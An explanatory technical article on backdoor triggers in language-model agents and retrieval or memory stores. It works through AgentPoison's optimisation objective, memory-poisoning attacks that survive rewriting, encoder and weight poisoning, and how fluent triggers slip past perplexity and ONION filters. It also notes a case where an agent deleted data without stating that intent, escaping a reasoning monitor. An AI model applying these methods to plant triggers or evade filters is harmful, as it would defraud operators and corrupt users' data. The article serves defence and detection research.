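# Detecting optimised, fluent backdoor triggers in language models and retrieval-augmented agents

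## What a backdoor trigger is and where it can be caught

A backdoor trigger is a piece of text that switches on behaviour an attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, a backdoored language model, or an agent built around one, handles its inputs normally, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers first showed the effect in image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates this work to 2017, when a team added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. The resulting classifier mislabelled any picture with the patch.

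In text, a trigger can be a rare string of characters, a common word or a whole clause. An attacker can write one by hand or use a program to find an optimised trigger. The program tries many wordings, scores each against a stated objective and keeps the best. If the program must also keep the text readable, it can produce a fluent trigger, which a language model rates about as probable as ordinary text of the same kind. A filter that looks for garbled text is unlikely to catch a fluent trigger.

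### One request to the refund agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent consists of a language model, software that can issue payments, and a store of a few thousand past cases, each pairing a customer's message with what the shop did about it. Before acting on a new message, the agent looks up similar cases to use as precedents. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents of this design with AgentPoison, their method for optimising triggers.

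Now an attacker adds one case, the planted entry, to the store. Its customer message reads like the others, except that it contains the trigger, a short phrase that other customers are unlikely to use. The recorded outcome is a full refund with no check on the order. Some days later the attacker, posing as a customer, asks for a refund and includes the same phrase in the message.

The message goes first to the encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The list is the text's embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The same encoder has already processed the customer's half of every stored case, so the agent can compare the new message with all of them. It does so by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

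$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the new message be (3, 4) and a stored case (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9+16) = 5, so dividing 24 by 5×5 gives a similarity of 0.96. A case at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0, meaning the encoder represents the two texts as unrelated.

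The software takes the most similar cases, say three, and pastes them into the model's prompt as worked examples. When the message contains the trigger, the planted case ranks first. The prompt now holds an example in which a very similar message led to a full refund without checks, and the model outputs the command for a full refund, which the payment software runs.

Without the phrase, the planted case ranks far lower. The agent retrieves three legitimate cases and asks for an order number, and nobody notices anything wrong. The attack requires no change to the language model.

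This attack can fail because the planted case is not retrieved or because the model does not follow it once retrieved. Studies therefore report two figures, a retrieval success rate and an end-to-end success rate. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), a study of defences for agent memory, counts a retrieval as successful when it returns at least one planted entry. The end-to-end rate is the retrieval success rate multiplied by the chance that the agent then carries out the attacker's action. If the planted case is retrieved for 80% of triggered messages and the model follows it 70% of those times, the end-to-end rate is 56%.

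The damage can also spread if the shop files every closed case, because the fraudulent refund then becomes another precedent, this one written by the agent. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for tracing triggers through an agent's planning, memory and tool use, models attacks in which the attacker alters one component's output and later steps spread the effect by reusing that output.

### Where the backdoor sits and who could put it there

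The refund agent has a store backdoor, which is contained entirely in the planted entry, so deleting that entry removes it. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can add a few entries to the store. They say this could happen if an outside company hosts the store or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, regard direct access to the memory as a strong assumption, and they studied attackers who lack it. Such attackers put text where the agent will read it, in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and rely on the agent to save it. The agent may save the text because:

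- the text contains an instruction to remember it;
- the agent's standing instructions tell it to keep anything useful;
- the conversation has grown too long and the agent condenses it into notes;
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

These attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They used plainly written instructions and made-up facts, so the figure does not apply to optimised triggers. An optimised trigger depends on its exact wording, which a summary may well lose, and only the explicit instruction gets text saved word for word.

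The general risk extends beyond laboratories. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats memory poisoning as a separate class of risk in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). It cites a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, where a routine developer workflow could leave an attacker's instructions in place for later sessions.

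A weight backdoor is stored in the numbers a model learned in training. Microsoft describes it as a learned conditional instruction, as distinct from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. Anyone who can get text into the training data could plant one. In an example from NIST, a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, and an attacker buys some of the domains and replaces their content. Contractors could also plant a backdoor through the training examples they supply, and a supplier could offer a finished model that already contains one. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents with a fixed trigger were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while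 100 were not. NIST also cites backdoors that persisted through later fine-tuning and safety training, so retraining may not remove one.

People tend to forget that the encoder is also a model, often a free download, and that a backdoor in it can change which texts are retrieved for a triggered query. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, consider a malicious provider who supplies an encoder to a victim with a clean, well-guarded document collection. Without adding anything to the collection, the attacker can make the encoder rank useful documents low, keep one existing document near the top, or return such poor results that the agent keeps searching and runs up costs. In their tests of the first attack, the triggers were two ordinary English words and a symbol, all fixed in advance. Adding one to a question cut answer quality by 19 to 31 points on a 100-point scale of overlap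 with the correct answer. On questions without a trigger, the backdoored encoder stayed within 2 points of the original encoder's score.

Some attacks must compromise two locations at once. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) poisoned an encoder's training data so that it learned to match ungrammatical queries with ungrammatical passages, and then planted ungrammatical passages in the store. These made up only 0.048% of the store, but that is still about 10,000 of its 21 million passages. *EvolvAttack* (2026) compromises both the weights and the memory store of an agent that processes images as well as text. The trigger has no effect when the memory is empty, and the backdoor becomes reliable only once the agent retrieves a contaminated memory while the visual trigger is present.

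The refund scenario is realistic only if the attacker can get both an entry into the data store and the trigger into a query. Gowda points out that the second step needs its own access, such as control of the page where users type, or a prompt injection. In the shop this is easy, because anyone can be a customer. At a hospital where only staff write queries, it is a serious obstacle. The grammar attack avoids this obstacle because innocent users set off the backdoor with their own mistakes, but the attacker can no longer choose when that happens.

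### Poisoned documents and prompt injection

Many attacks on a retrieval store need no trigger. An attacker could plant a false returns policy in the shop's retrieval store, worded to match a common question, and every customer who asked that question would get the false answer. PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that NIST describes, works this way. The query contains no special phrase, so a detector that inspects queries has nothing to find, even if it is good at detecting triggers.

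Mixing up the two kinds also distorts measurements of the attack. Gowda notes that earlier attempts to reproduce AgentPoison used plain queries, although the attack is designed for queries that contain the trigger. Restoring the trigger raised the measured retrieval success rate from 0.25 to 1.00. A defence tested with plain queries would have looked effective because the attack was barely active without its trigger.

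Some attacks fall between the two kinds. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 hand-checked test cases, some of which plant an entry that stays harmless until a certain occasion arises. For example, a note tells the agent to copy the end-of-month financial report to an outside address. The occasion acts as a trigger, but nobody optimised it and no particular wording matters. Other cases plant a single false record or split the lie across several notes. In one of these, the first note mentions two systems, the second praises the newer one, and the third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. With no defence in place, 55% to 67% of all the hand-written cases produced the attacker's result, depending on the model.

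Prompt injection is broader still. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in a web page can override the developer's. Dash and colleagues distinguish memory poisoning from ordinary injection by persistence: an ordinary injection must be in the model's input every time, whereas a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. NIST classifies the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource that the model reads at run time. In its glossary, NIST uses "backdoor" only for models poisoned in training, so by that definition the refund agent has no backdoor.

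Many injection filters look for commands, but neither the planted refund case nor the trigger phrase contains one. The refund case only records something the shop supposedly did.

### Perplexity and error rates

Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Such models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens:

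$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Equivalently, perplexity is 1 divided by the $T$-th root of the product of the $T$ token probabilities. If five tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/1024, its fifth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the 1/8 becomes 1/8192, a plausible value for a word that makes no sense where it stands, the perplexity rises to 16.

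The figure depends on the scoring model, so another model will give the same sentence a different figure. Attackers can compute it as easily as defenders can, and Chen and colleagues' search keeps its logarithm under a limit.

Most detectors score a text and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the shop tests a detector on 200 triggered messages and 1,000 harmless ones. If it flags 170 triggered messages and 20 harmless ones, its true positive rate is 85% and its false positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so both rates are needed to judge a detector.

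AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless item. For example, if two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless messages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value far below 0.5 is also informative because the score can be reversed, so Xu and colleagues report how far a detector's AUROC lies from chance in either direction.

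A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use. An operator has to run it at one threshold, usually one with very few false alarms, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many attacks they catch there. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are.

### Five points at which to look

A defender can check a model before adopting it, an entry when the agent writes it, a query when it arrives, the model while it computes, and the agent when it acts. The evidence available at each point depends on where the backdoor is.

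| Point of detection | Store backdoor | Weight backdoor | Encoder backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adopting a model | No evidence | The language model's weights and test behaviour | The encoder's weights and test behaviour |
| When an entry is written | The planted entry | No evidence | None, unless the attacker also plants passages |
| When a query arrives | The trigger and the retrieved entries | The trigger | The trigger and odd search results |
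| While the model computes | The effect of the trigger and the planted entry | The effect of the trigger | Only the effect of what the encoder returned |
| When the agent acts | The action | The action | The action, if there is a suspicious one |

Checking a model before adoption gives testers more time, because no customer is waiting. A tester with the model's files can examine the weights and run as many trials as the budget allows. Microsoft's scanner for openly released models works at this stage, but it needs the files, so it cannot examine a model that a company reaches only through a remote service. No scan of the weights will find the refund agent's backdoor, because the model's weights are clean. A scan of the language model also leaves the encoder unexamined. A backdoor like the one in *EvolvAttack* could pass behavioural tests that run the model with an empty memory.

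A check has the most information about an entry when the entry is being written. Bhowmik (2026) compared defences at different stages in *The Price of Safety* and notes that a check at writing has the whole conversational turn and the speaker's identity, whereas a check at reading may have only a short extracted string. A check at writing does not have the future query, however. Gao and colleagues found that simple consistency checks at writing stopped many directly false records, but did not reliably stop lies split across several entries or entries that take effect only in a particular situation, each of which looks harmless on its own.

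*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises two further objections: a forged entry can look ordinary, or an attacker can plant so many that they become the norm. Both apply to the refund store. A cryptographic signature does not solve the problem, since it proves which component wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true. However, unlike the dormant notes in Gao's tests, a planted entry for an optimised trigger has to contain the trigger, and the search that produced the trigger may have given it an unusual embedding. This may help a defender, but experiments on optimised triggers, rather than hand-written notes, are needed to show whether the trace is strong enough to use.

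When a query arrives, a check can read its text, compute its perplexity and examine its embedding. After retrieval, it can also read the retrieved entries. The trigger and the planted entry are then present together for the first time, so this is the natural point to examine why the query retrieved that entry. The check has to be quick, and it runs on every request, so it can repeatedly exclude a legitimate entry that it wrongly flags.

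A defender who runs the model on their own machines can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the prompt. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on those numbers, may detect the effect of a trigger whose wording looks ordinary. Customers of a remote service usually cannot do this. Probing also doesn't help much when the fault is in the encoder, because the language model is then working normally on bad material.

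The last place to catch a backdoor is the agent's action. A rule that no refund goes out without a valid order number would block the fraudulent payment wherever the backdoor was, and the person writing it would not need to know anything about triggers. Such rules only catch actions that are plainly wrong. They would miss a modest refund to a customer with a real order, or an answer that is worse because the encoder ranked the right document too low.

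## How a trigger is optimised to retrieve planted text and still read naturally

The attacker in the refund shop needs a phrase that retrieves the planted case whatever else the message says, leaves other customers' messages unaffected, gets the model to copy the refund, and reads like something a customer might write. Finding one by hand is slow because small changes in wording shift an embedding in ways that are hard to predict. Chen and colleagues automated the search in AgentPoison, and later attacks have reused parts of their method.

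### The four terms of the objective

The attacker wants as many triggered queries as possible to end in the chosen action, and ordinary queries to get their usual answers. A program can't easily optimise that directly. Retrieval either picks an entry or doesn't, so a slightly better trigger often changes nothing that the program can measure. Chen and colleagues therefore used four quantities that change more gradually. Let $t$ be the trigger, $q\oplus t$ a query with the trigger inserted, and $E$ the encoder. The search looks for the trigger that solves

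$$\min_t\; L_{uni}(t)+\lambda L_{cpt}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{tar}(t)\le\eta_{tar},\;\; L_{coh}(t)\le\eta_{coh}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms in the sum, and each $\eta$ is a limit. The program computes all four terms on a sample $Q$ of ordinary queries.

**Uniqueness**, $L_{uni}$, moves triggered queries away from ordinary ones. The attacker sorts the embeddings of ordinary stored queries into $N$ clusters, finds the centre $c_n$ of each, and measures the average distance from the triggered queries to those centres:

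$$L_{uni}(t)=-\frac{1}{N\,|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t)-c_n\rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, a greater distance gives a lower loss. For embeddings of length 1, distance and cosine similarity each determine the other, since $\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$. If a new trigger increases the distance between a query and a legitimate case from 0.6 to 1.4, their cosine similarity falls from 0.82 to 0.02, and that case no longer competes with the planted one for retrieval.

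The planted entry is an ordinary query with the trigger added, so its embedding lies in the same remote region as those of triggered queries. A detector can search that region, but it will also find legitimate but unusual entries, such as a shop's only refund request in Portuguese.

**Compactness**, $L_{cpt}$, gathers the triggered queries together. Without it they could all be far from ordinary queries but in different directions, and one planted entry would be close to only a few of them. The term is the average distance from each triggered query to their mean embedding $\bar E(t)$:

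$$L_{cpt}(t)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus t)-\bar E(t)\rVert$$

When this loss is low, a message about a late parcel and one about a broken kettle get nearly the same embedding if both contain the trigger. The trigger then affects the embedding more than the customer's request does. A defender could test for this by deleting a phrase and measuring how far the embedding moves. Several planted entries also form a tight group in the store, which a defender could look for. A single entry doesn't form a group, and Chen and colleagues still reached an average retrieval success rate of 62% with one.

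The **target action** term, $L_{tar}$, is minus the average probability that the language model gives to the attacker's action when it has the triggered query and the retrieved entries. This term leaves little trace in the trigger's wording, but there is evidence in the planted entries, which pair the same phrase with the same action each time.

That pairing can be hard to notice. For the driving agent, Chen and colleagues inserted the trigger into genuine past cases in which the car had stopped, and left the outcomes unchanged. Each planted case is correct apart from a few extra words, so a reviewer who checks cases one by one will find no wrong decision. The reviewer would have to compare entries to see that an unusual phrase always comes with a stop.

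**Coherence**, $L_{coh}$, is the log perplexity of the whole triggered query under a small language model, GPT-2. It is the only term meant to remove a sign of the attack. However, it averages over every token, so a few improbable words may have little effect on the score of a long, otherwise ordinary query. A detector may still find them by scoring the query in pieces or with a different language model.

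### The search in outline

A language model suggests a phrase related to the agent's task, and the search then replaces one token at a time. Gradients from the encoder estimate how each possible replacement would change the loss, narrowing the vocabulary to a shortlist. The program samples candidates from the shortlist at random, favouring coherent ones. It discards those that make the target action less likely, unless they already meet the limit set for that likelihood, and carries the best few into the next round.

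The limit on coherence is less strict in practice than in the formula. Chen and colleagues note that a suitable limit depends heavily on the data, and their search samples coherent tokens more often instead of rejecting every trigger above a fixed perplexity. It can therefore end with quite an improbable trigger if the more natural ones retrieve the planted text poorly.

The attacker needs a copy of an encoder to compute the gradients, though not necessarily the victim's. Triggers optimised on one encoder also worked on others, including an OpenAI encoder available only through a public API. The triggers transferred best between encoders with similar training. Keeping the choice of encoder secret is therefore weak protection.

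The two geometric terms can also apply to images. *MemVenom* (2026) describes an attack on web agents that retrieve memories by screenshot. The attack also aims for a compact cluster well away from ordinary observations, but it restricts the size, position and appearance of a visual trigger, whereas AgentPoison restricts perplexity.

### How often AgentPoison worked

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two types of encoder. They counted a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry was planted. They chose this strict criterion because some agents filter the retrieved entries and could discard a lone planted one. The percentages below are averages over the four combinations for each agent.

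| Agent | Store | Planted entries | Effect the attacker wanted | Retrieval | Target action, given retrieval | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 past cases | 20 | A sudden stop that changes the car's path | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | A wrong or unhelpful answer | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 700 past cases | 2 | A command that deletes data | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

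Over all twelve combinations, the retrieval success rate was 81.2%, the model produced the target action in 59.4% of successful retrievals, and 62.6% of triggered queries had the effect the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary queries fell by 0.74% on average, though one question-answering combination lost four points.

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' *AGENTPOISON* reports an average "attack success rate" of over 80% (at least 80% in the conference version). This matches the retrieval figure, so a reader who takes it for the share of attacks that do damage will overestimate that share by almost 20 points. The abstract also says that planted entries make up less than 0.1% of the store. This is true for driving and question answering, but not for the store of 700 entries, where the two planted entries make up 0.29%.

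The end-to-end figure of 62.6% is higher than the retrieval and action rates imply. If the agent must first retrieve planted entries and then produce the target action, the two rates multiply to about 48%. Part of the gap may come from the strict retrieval criterion, since a mixture of planted and genuine entries can also mislead an agent. In question answering, a larger part probably comes from ordinary mistakes.

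BadChain, one of the comparison attacks, uses a readable but unusual phrase that a language model writes without optimising it for retrieval. In one question-answering setting with Llama 3, BadChain had a retrieval success rate of 1.2% and never produced the target action, yet its end-to-end rate was 45.1%. The same agent was wrong 49% of the time without any attack, so only about 23 points of AgentPoison's 72.5% end-to-end rate in that setting are clearly due to the attack.

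The gap has a different cause for health records, because an agent would not delete patient data by chance half the time. With Llama 3 and one of the encoders, the agent retrieved only planted entries for 96.7% of queries and issued the delete command for 68.9%, but it stated the intention to delete in 7.7% of successful retrievals. The model most likely copied the command from the examples and skipped the sentence announcing it. A monitor that read only the agent's stated reasoning would have missed most of these deletions.

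The retrieval rates are better evidence of what optimisation adds. BadChain's phrases averaged 27% across the same twelve combinations, compared with 81% for AgentPoison's. A detector that catches hand-written phrases may therefore be catching triggers that would seldom have worked on a retrieval agent.

### The price of fluency

Chen and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, using GPT-3.5 and one type of encoder, to see what each contributes. Each cell gives the retrieval success rate, followed by the perplexity of the triggered queries.

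| Term removed | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0%, 14.8 | 65.5%, 76.6 | 98.9%, 505.0 |
| Uniqueness | 57.4%, 13.7 | 25.5%, 63.7 | 65.6%, 643.9 |
| Compactness | 63.0%, 14.2 | 38.6%, 67.1 | 82.0%, 622.5 |
| Target action | 81.3%, 14.9 | 57.1%, 71.5 | 90.2%, 581.0 |
| Coherence | 83.5%, 36.6 | 67.7%, 81.8 | 95.4%, 955.4 |

Retrieval depends mostly on the two geometric terms. Removing the uniqueness term lowers the retrieval rate for question answering from 65.5% to 25.5%. This is encouraging for defenders who work with embeddings, because an attacker who moves the trigger to a less unusual position to avoid detection also makes the attack much less effective.

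Keeping the trigger fluent barely reduces the attack's success against the driving agent. Dropping the coherence term raises perplexity from 14.8 to 36.6 but improves retrieval by only 3.5 points and the end-to-end rate by less than one, so an attacker has no good reason to leave it out. Fluency may reduce success more for health records, where the end-to-end rate was 58.3% with the coherence term and 70.5% without it. However, removing the target-action term raised the rate to 83.6%, even though that term is meant to increase it. The experiment used 100 test queries and a partly random search, so individual results deserve some caution.

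Is a query with a perplexity of 505 fluent? It is some 34 times the driving agent's figure.

Part of the difference may come from length. Suppose each ordinary token has probability 1/16 and each trigger token 1/4,096. Five trigger tokens in a message with 45 ordinary tokens give a perplexity of about 28. With only five ordinary tokens, the perplexity is 256. Health-record queries are short, and names and codes would make them improbable even without a trigger.

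Fluency is relative to ordinary text of the same kind, so triggered health-record queries should be compared with health-record queries that have no trigger. The ablation doesn't include the perplexity of those queries, but Chen and colleagues plot triggered and ordinary queries together and call their perplexities almost inseparable. However, their published example for the health-record agent is a pair of unrelated words, which a nurse reading the request would probably notice. The driving example reads like a slightly clumsy instruction. The driving results are therefore fair evidence about fluent triggers, while the health-record results concern an optimised trigger whose fluency is doubtful.

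### What happened when others measured it

In 2026 Gowda rebuilt the attack by adding five planted entries to a store of 1,000 harmless synthetic ones. Retrieval success rose from 0.25 to 1.00 when the test queries contained the trigger, because the trigger raised a query's cosine similarity to the planted text from about 0.45 to about 0.78. Success stayed at 1.00 as the store grew from 50 to 1,000 entries, while two attacks without optimised triggers fell from 0.70 to 0.14 and from 0.65 to 0.07.

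The perfect score is partly due to Gowda's test being easier than Chen's. Gowda counted a success if any of the top five entries was planted, whereas Chen and colleagues required all of them to be planted.

The attack was much less successful at making the model act on the planted text than at getting that text retrieved. When GPT-4o-mini answered in text, it carried out the attacker's action in 20% of cases. When Gowda gave it five tools, for functions such as email, file reading and security settings, the rate rose to 48% (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%, 50 queries). The agent retrieved planted text in 47 of those 50 queries, so most of the attack's failures came after retrieval. GPT-2, an old model without safety training, complied in 90% of the text cases.

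These rates don't transfer directly to the refund agent, because Gowda's planted entries included openly worded commands, such as an order to override safety checks. A safety-trained model is more likely to reject such commands than a plausible record of a past refund.

Agents built on newer models also retrieve planted text without always meeting the attacker's objective. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, tested several memory systems with optimised planted texts. In the Letta memory system, an agent using GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved planted text for every later task but met the attacker's objective in only 15.09% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent retrieved planted text 72.21% of the time and met the objective in 46.26% of tasks. A defender who compared the two agents only by retrieval rate could wrongly conclude that the first was more vulnerable.

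### Memory that rewrites what it stores

AgentPoison assumes that the store keeps the planted text word for word. In many agents, however, a language model now reads the conversation, picks out what seems worth keeping and saves its own version. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested the GhostWriter attack on a range of agents and found that its payloads always reached memory except in Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it.

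Such rewriting can stop an optimised trigger from working. In Gowda's test on Mem0, AgentPoison's retrieval rate dropped from 1.00 to 0.00. Mem0 reworded the triggers, and the new wording no longer had the embedding needed for retrieval, so the attack failed even though the system had no trigger detector.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present an attack designed to get past this step. Gao and colleagues' benchmark of memory-poisoning cases has the same name, but it is a separate work and does not use optimised triggers. Wang's attacker cannot write to the store. The planted text arrives through a conversation in a shared workspace or a document that the agent reads, and the memory system controls what happens to it.

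A memory system may defeat an AgentPoison entry by dropping the trigger as noise, rewording it, or saving the trigger and the malicious content as separate memories, so that a triggered query retrieves only the harmless trigger text. Wang and colleagues add a sentence that links the two, so that the malicious statement makes sense only together with the trigger. They also make the trigger look like a name, because language models usually keep the names of people, places and companies in summaries.

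Three terms guide the search for the trigger:

- **Entity masquerading** uses a model that labels names in text. The loss falls as that model becomes more confident that each token of the trigger belongs to a name.
- **Concentration** is close to AgentPoison's compactness. It is the average squared distance between the triggered texts and their mean embedding.
- **Isolation** keeps triggered texts away from the clusters of ordinary ones, but only up to a set margin.

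In AgentPoison, moving a triggered text further from a cluster always lowers the loss. Wang's version uses a margin, so once the text is far enough from a cluster, moving it further no longer lowers the loss. The loss therefore does not push the planted entry to the outer edge of the space, where an outlier detector would find it most easily. How much this helps the attacker depends on the margin.

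The objective also has no perplexity term. Any fluency these triggers have comes from starting from a plausible name and from the surrounding sentence.

### Results on rewriting memories

Wang and colleagues tested a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each had 2,000 ordinary memories, and the attacker planted one more with a single message. The table shows the range of end-to-end success rates across the three agents. The middle column gives results for Wang's optimised trigger when it is placed next to the malicious content without a linking sentence.

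| Memory system | AgentPoison | Wang's trigger, no linking sentence | Wang's full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store, text kept as written | 0.43–0.72 | 0.48–0.91 | 0.92–0.99 |
| A-Mem | 0.06–0.31 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.89–0.90 |
| LangMem | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Mem0 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 | 0.91–0.95 |

AgentPoison has almost no effect in LangMem and Mem0, which agrees with Gowda's separate result on Mem0. However, Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to a setting it was not built for, since its attacker normally writes directly to the store. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that a trigger optimised to look like a name still fails completely in two of the systems if nothing ties it to the malicious content.

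The attack's success also depends on how the trigger is optimised. In Mem0, removing the entity term lowered the medical agent's end-to-end rate from 0.94 to 0.36, and removing concentration lowered it to 0.30. The attack still worked at least 90% of the time after 40 further rounds of harmless conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated or dropped entries.

A name used as a trigger can look suspicious because it may occur in only one memory and refer to nobody the user has dealt with. But genuine new clients and suppliers also have no history when they first appear in a memory store, so an unfamiliar name can justify little more than a closer look.

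### Tests against perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Wang and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of the memory. It scored each candidate memory with GPT-2 and discarded any whose perplexity exceeded a threshold. The filter therefore examined planted entries but not the later queries that contain the trigger. Both attacks in the table use optimised triggers.

| Highest perplexity allowed | 75 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
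|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, end-to-end success | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Wang's attack, end-to-end success | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions under Wang's attack | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The strictest filter stopped AgentPoison and cut the success of Wang's attack by more than half, so even these triggers differ detectably from normal text. But it also removed useful memories, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 0.71. At a threshold of 150, where accuracy had mostly recovered, Wang's attack succeeded 87% of the time.

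Although AgentPoison optimises perplexity, it does worse against this filter than an attack that doesn't, probably because the search and the filter measure different texts. Chen's search makes the trigger fit into a user's query, while the filter scored the text on its way into memory, where the trigger stood beside unrelated malicious content. A planted entry can therefore look strange even if the later query does not, which is a reason to check both. Wang's attackers also did not adapt to the filter. An attacker who added a perplexity limit for the stored text might get more entries through.

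For the paraphrasing test, a second language model reworded both the candidate memories and the later queries. AgentPoison's success rate fell to 0.00 with all four paraphrasing models. Chen and colleagues had found their triggers fairly robust to paraphrasing for two of their three agents, but they reworded only the query, not the planted entries. Wang's attack kept a success rate of 0.77 to 0.89 because paraphrasers, like memory systems, tend to keep names unchanged. A defence that relies on rewording would also need to replace names, which would make an assistant much less useful because it would change the names of its user's doctors or clients.

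When Wang and colleagues tried the attack in a real product, it did much worse against Claude Opus 4.6 than against the other models. They used the ordinary chat interface of Hermes, an open-source agent, and presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5, in 71% of attempts with GPT-5.4, and in 12% with Claude. In an earlier experiment, where a separate memory system did the saving and the same Claude model only answered from what that system retrieved, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, Claude also decided what to save, and the trigger and the malicious content reached memory together in only 20% of attempts. Claude was far better at refusing to store the planted text than at ignoring it once it was in memory.

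## Perplexity and odd-word filters, and why fluent triggers pass them

Researchers built the first filters for backdoor triggers when most triggers were obviously out of place, such as a meaningless string of letters in the middle of a sentence or scraps of computer code after a question. A defender can find such text without knowing anything about the attack, because almost any language model gives it a low probability. Some filters score a whole text, some score one word at a time, and some compare two parts of a text, but a trigger that reads naturally can get past all of them.

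### A limit on whole-text perplexity

The simplest filter blocks any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas described this defence in 2023 for use against jailbreaks in which an optimiser finds a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the strings usually look like gibberish.

The defender needs genuine text to set the threshold. Qian (2026) scored Wikipedia passages with GPT-2 in *SilentRetrieval*, a study of attacks on retrieval stores, and found a mean perplexity of 28.4, with 95% of passages at or below 48.6. A threshold of 50 would therefore block slightly fewer than 5% of those passages.

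Later filters score smaller pieces of text, so that a long message cannot hide a few strange words.

### ONION's word-by-word score

ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for single words that don't belong. Its designers had in mind weight backdoors that an inserted word sets off. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures how the deletion changes the text's perplexity. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the original text and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$, the word's score is

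$$s_i=p_0-p_i$$

ONION removes the word if the score exceeds a threshold $t$.

Suppose a refund message contains a meaningless string of letters and has a perplexity of 180. Deleting the string lowers the perplexity to 40, so the string scores 180 − 40 = 140 and ONION removes it. Deleting "parcel" from the original message instead might raise the perplexity to 190, so "parcel" scores −10 and ONION keeps it.

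Suppose the attacker instead uses a fluent five-word phrase in a message with a perplexity of 45. Deleting one word from the phrase breaks its grammar and raises the perplexity to 60, which gives that word a score of −15. The other four words get negative scores for the same reason, so ONION flags nothing. It misses the trigger because it tests the removal of only one word at a time, and the trigger is the whole phrase.

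### Comparing two parts of a text

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, designed their filter for poisoned documents in a retrieval store. They expected such documents to vary more in fluency from one part to the next than genuine documents do. The filter splits a text $R$ into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and computes $f$, the logarithm of perplexity, for each. It then takes the difference and the maximum:

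$$PD(R)=f(R_1)-f(R_2),\qquad PM(R)=\max\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big)$$

The difference can reveal a text in which one part is fluent and the other garbled. If both parts are garbled, the difference may be near zero, and only the maximum reveals the problem. The defender computes both scores for 1,000 random texts from the store. A new text fails if its difference falls in the top or bottom 2.5% of that sample, or if its maximum falls in the top 2.5%.

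Suppose the two halves of a planted document are equal in length and have perplexities of 30 and 270. The perplexity of the whole is roughly √(30 × 270) = 90, so the document would pass a whole-text threshold of 100. A filter that compares the halves would take the difference between their log perplexities, 3.4 − 5.6 = −2.2, and reject the document if nearly all the sampled texts have differences between −1 and 1. But if a language model wrote the whole document, its halves might have perplexities of 30 and 36. The difference would then be only −0.18, and the document would pass.

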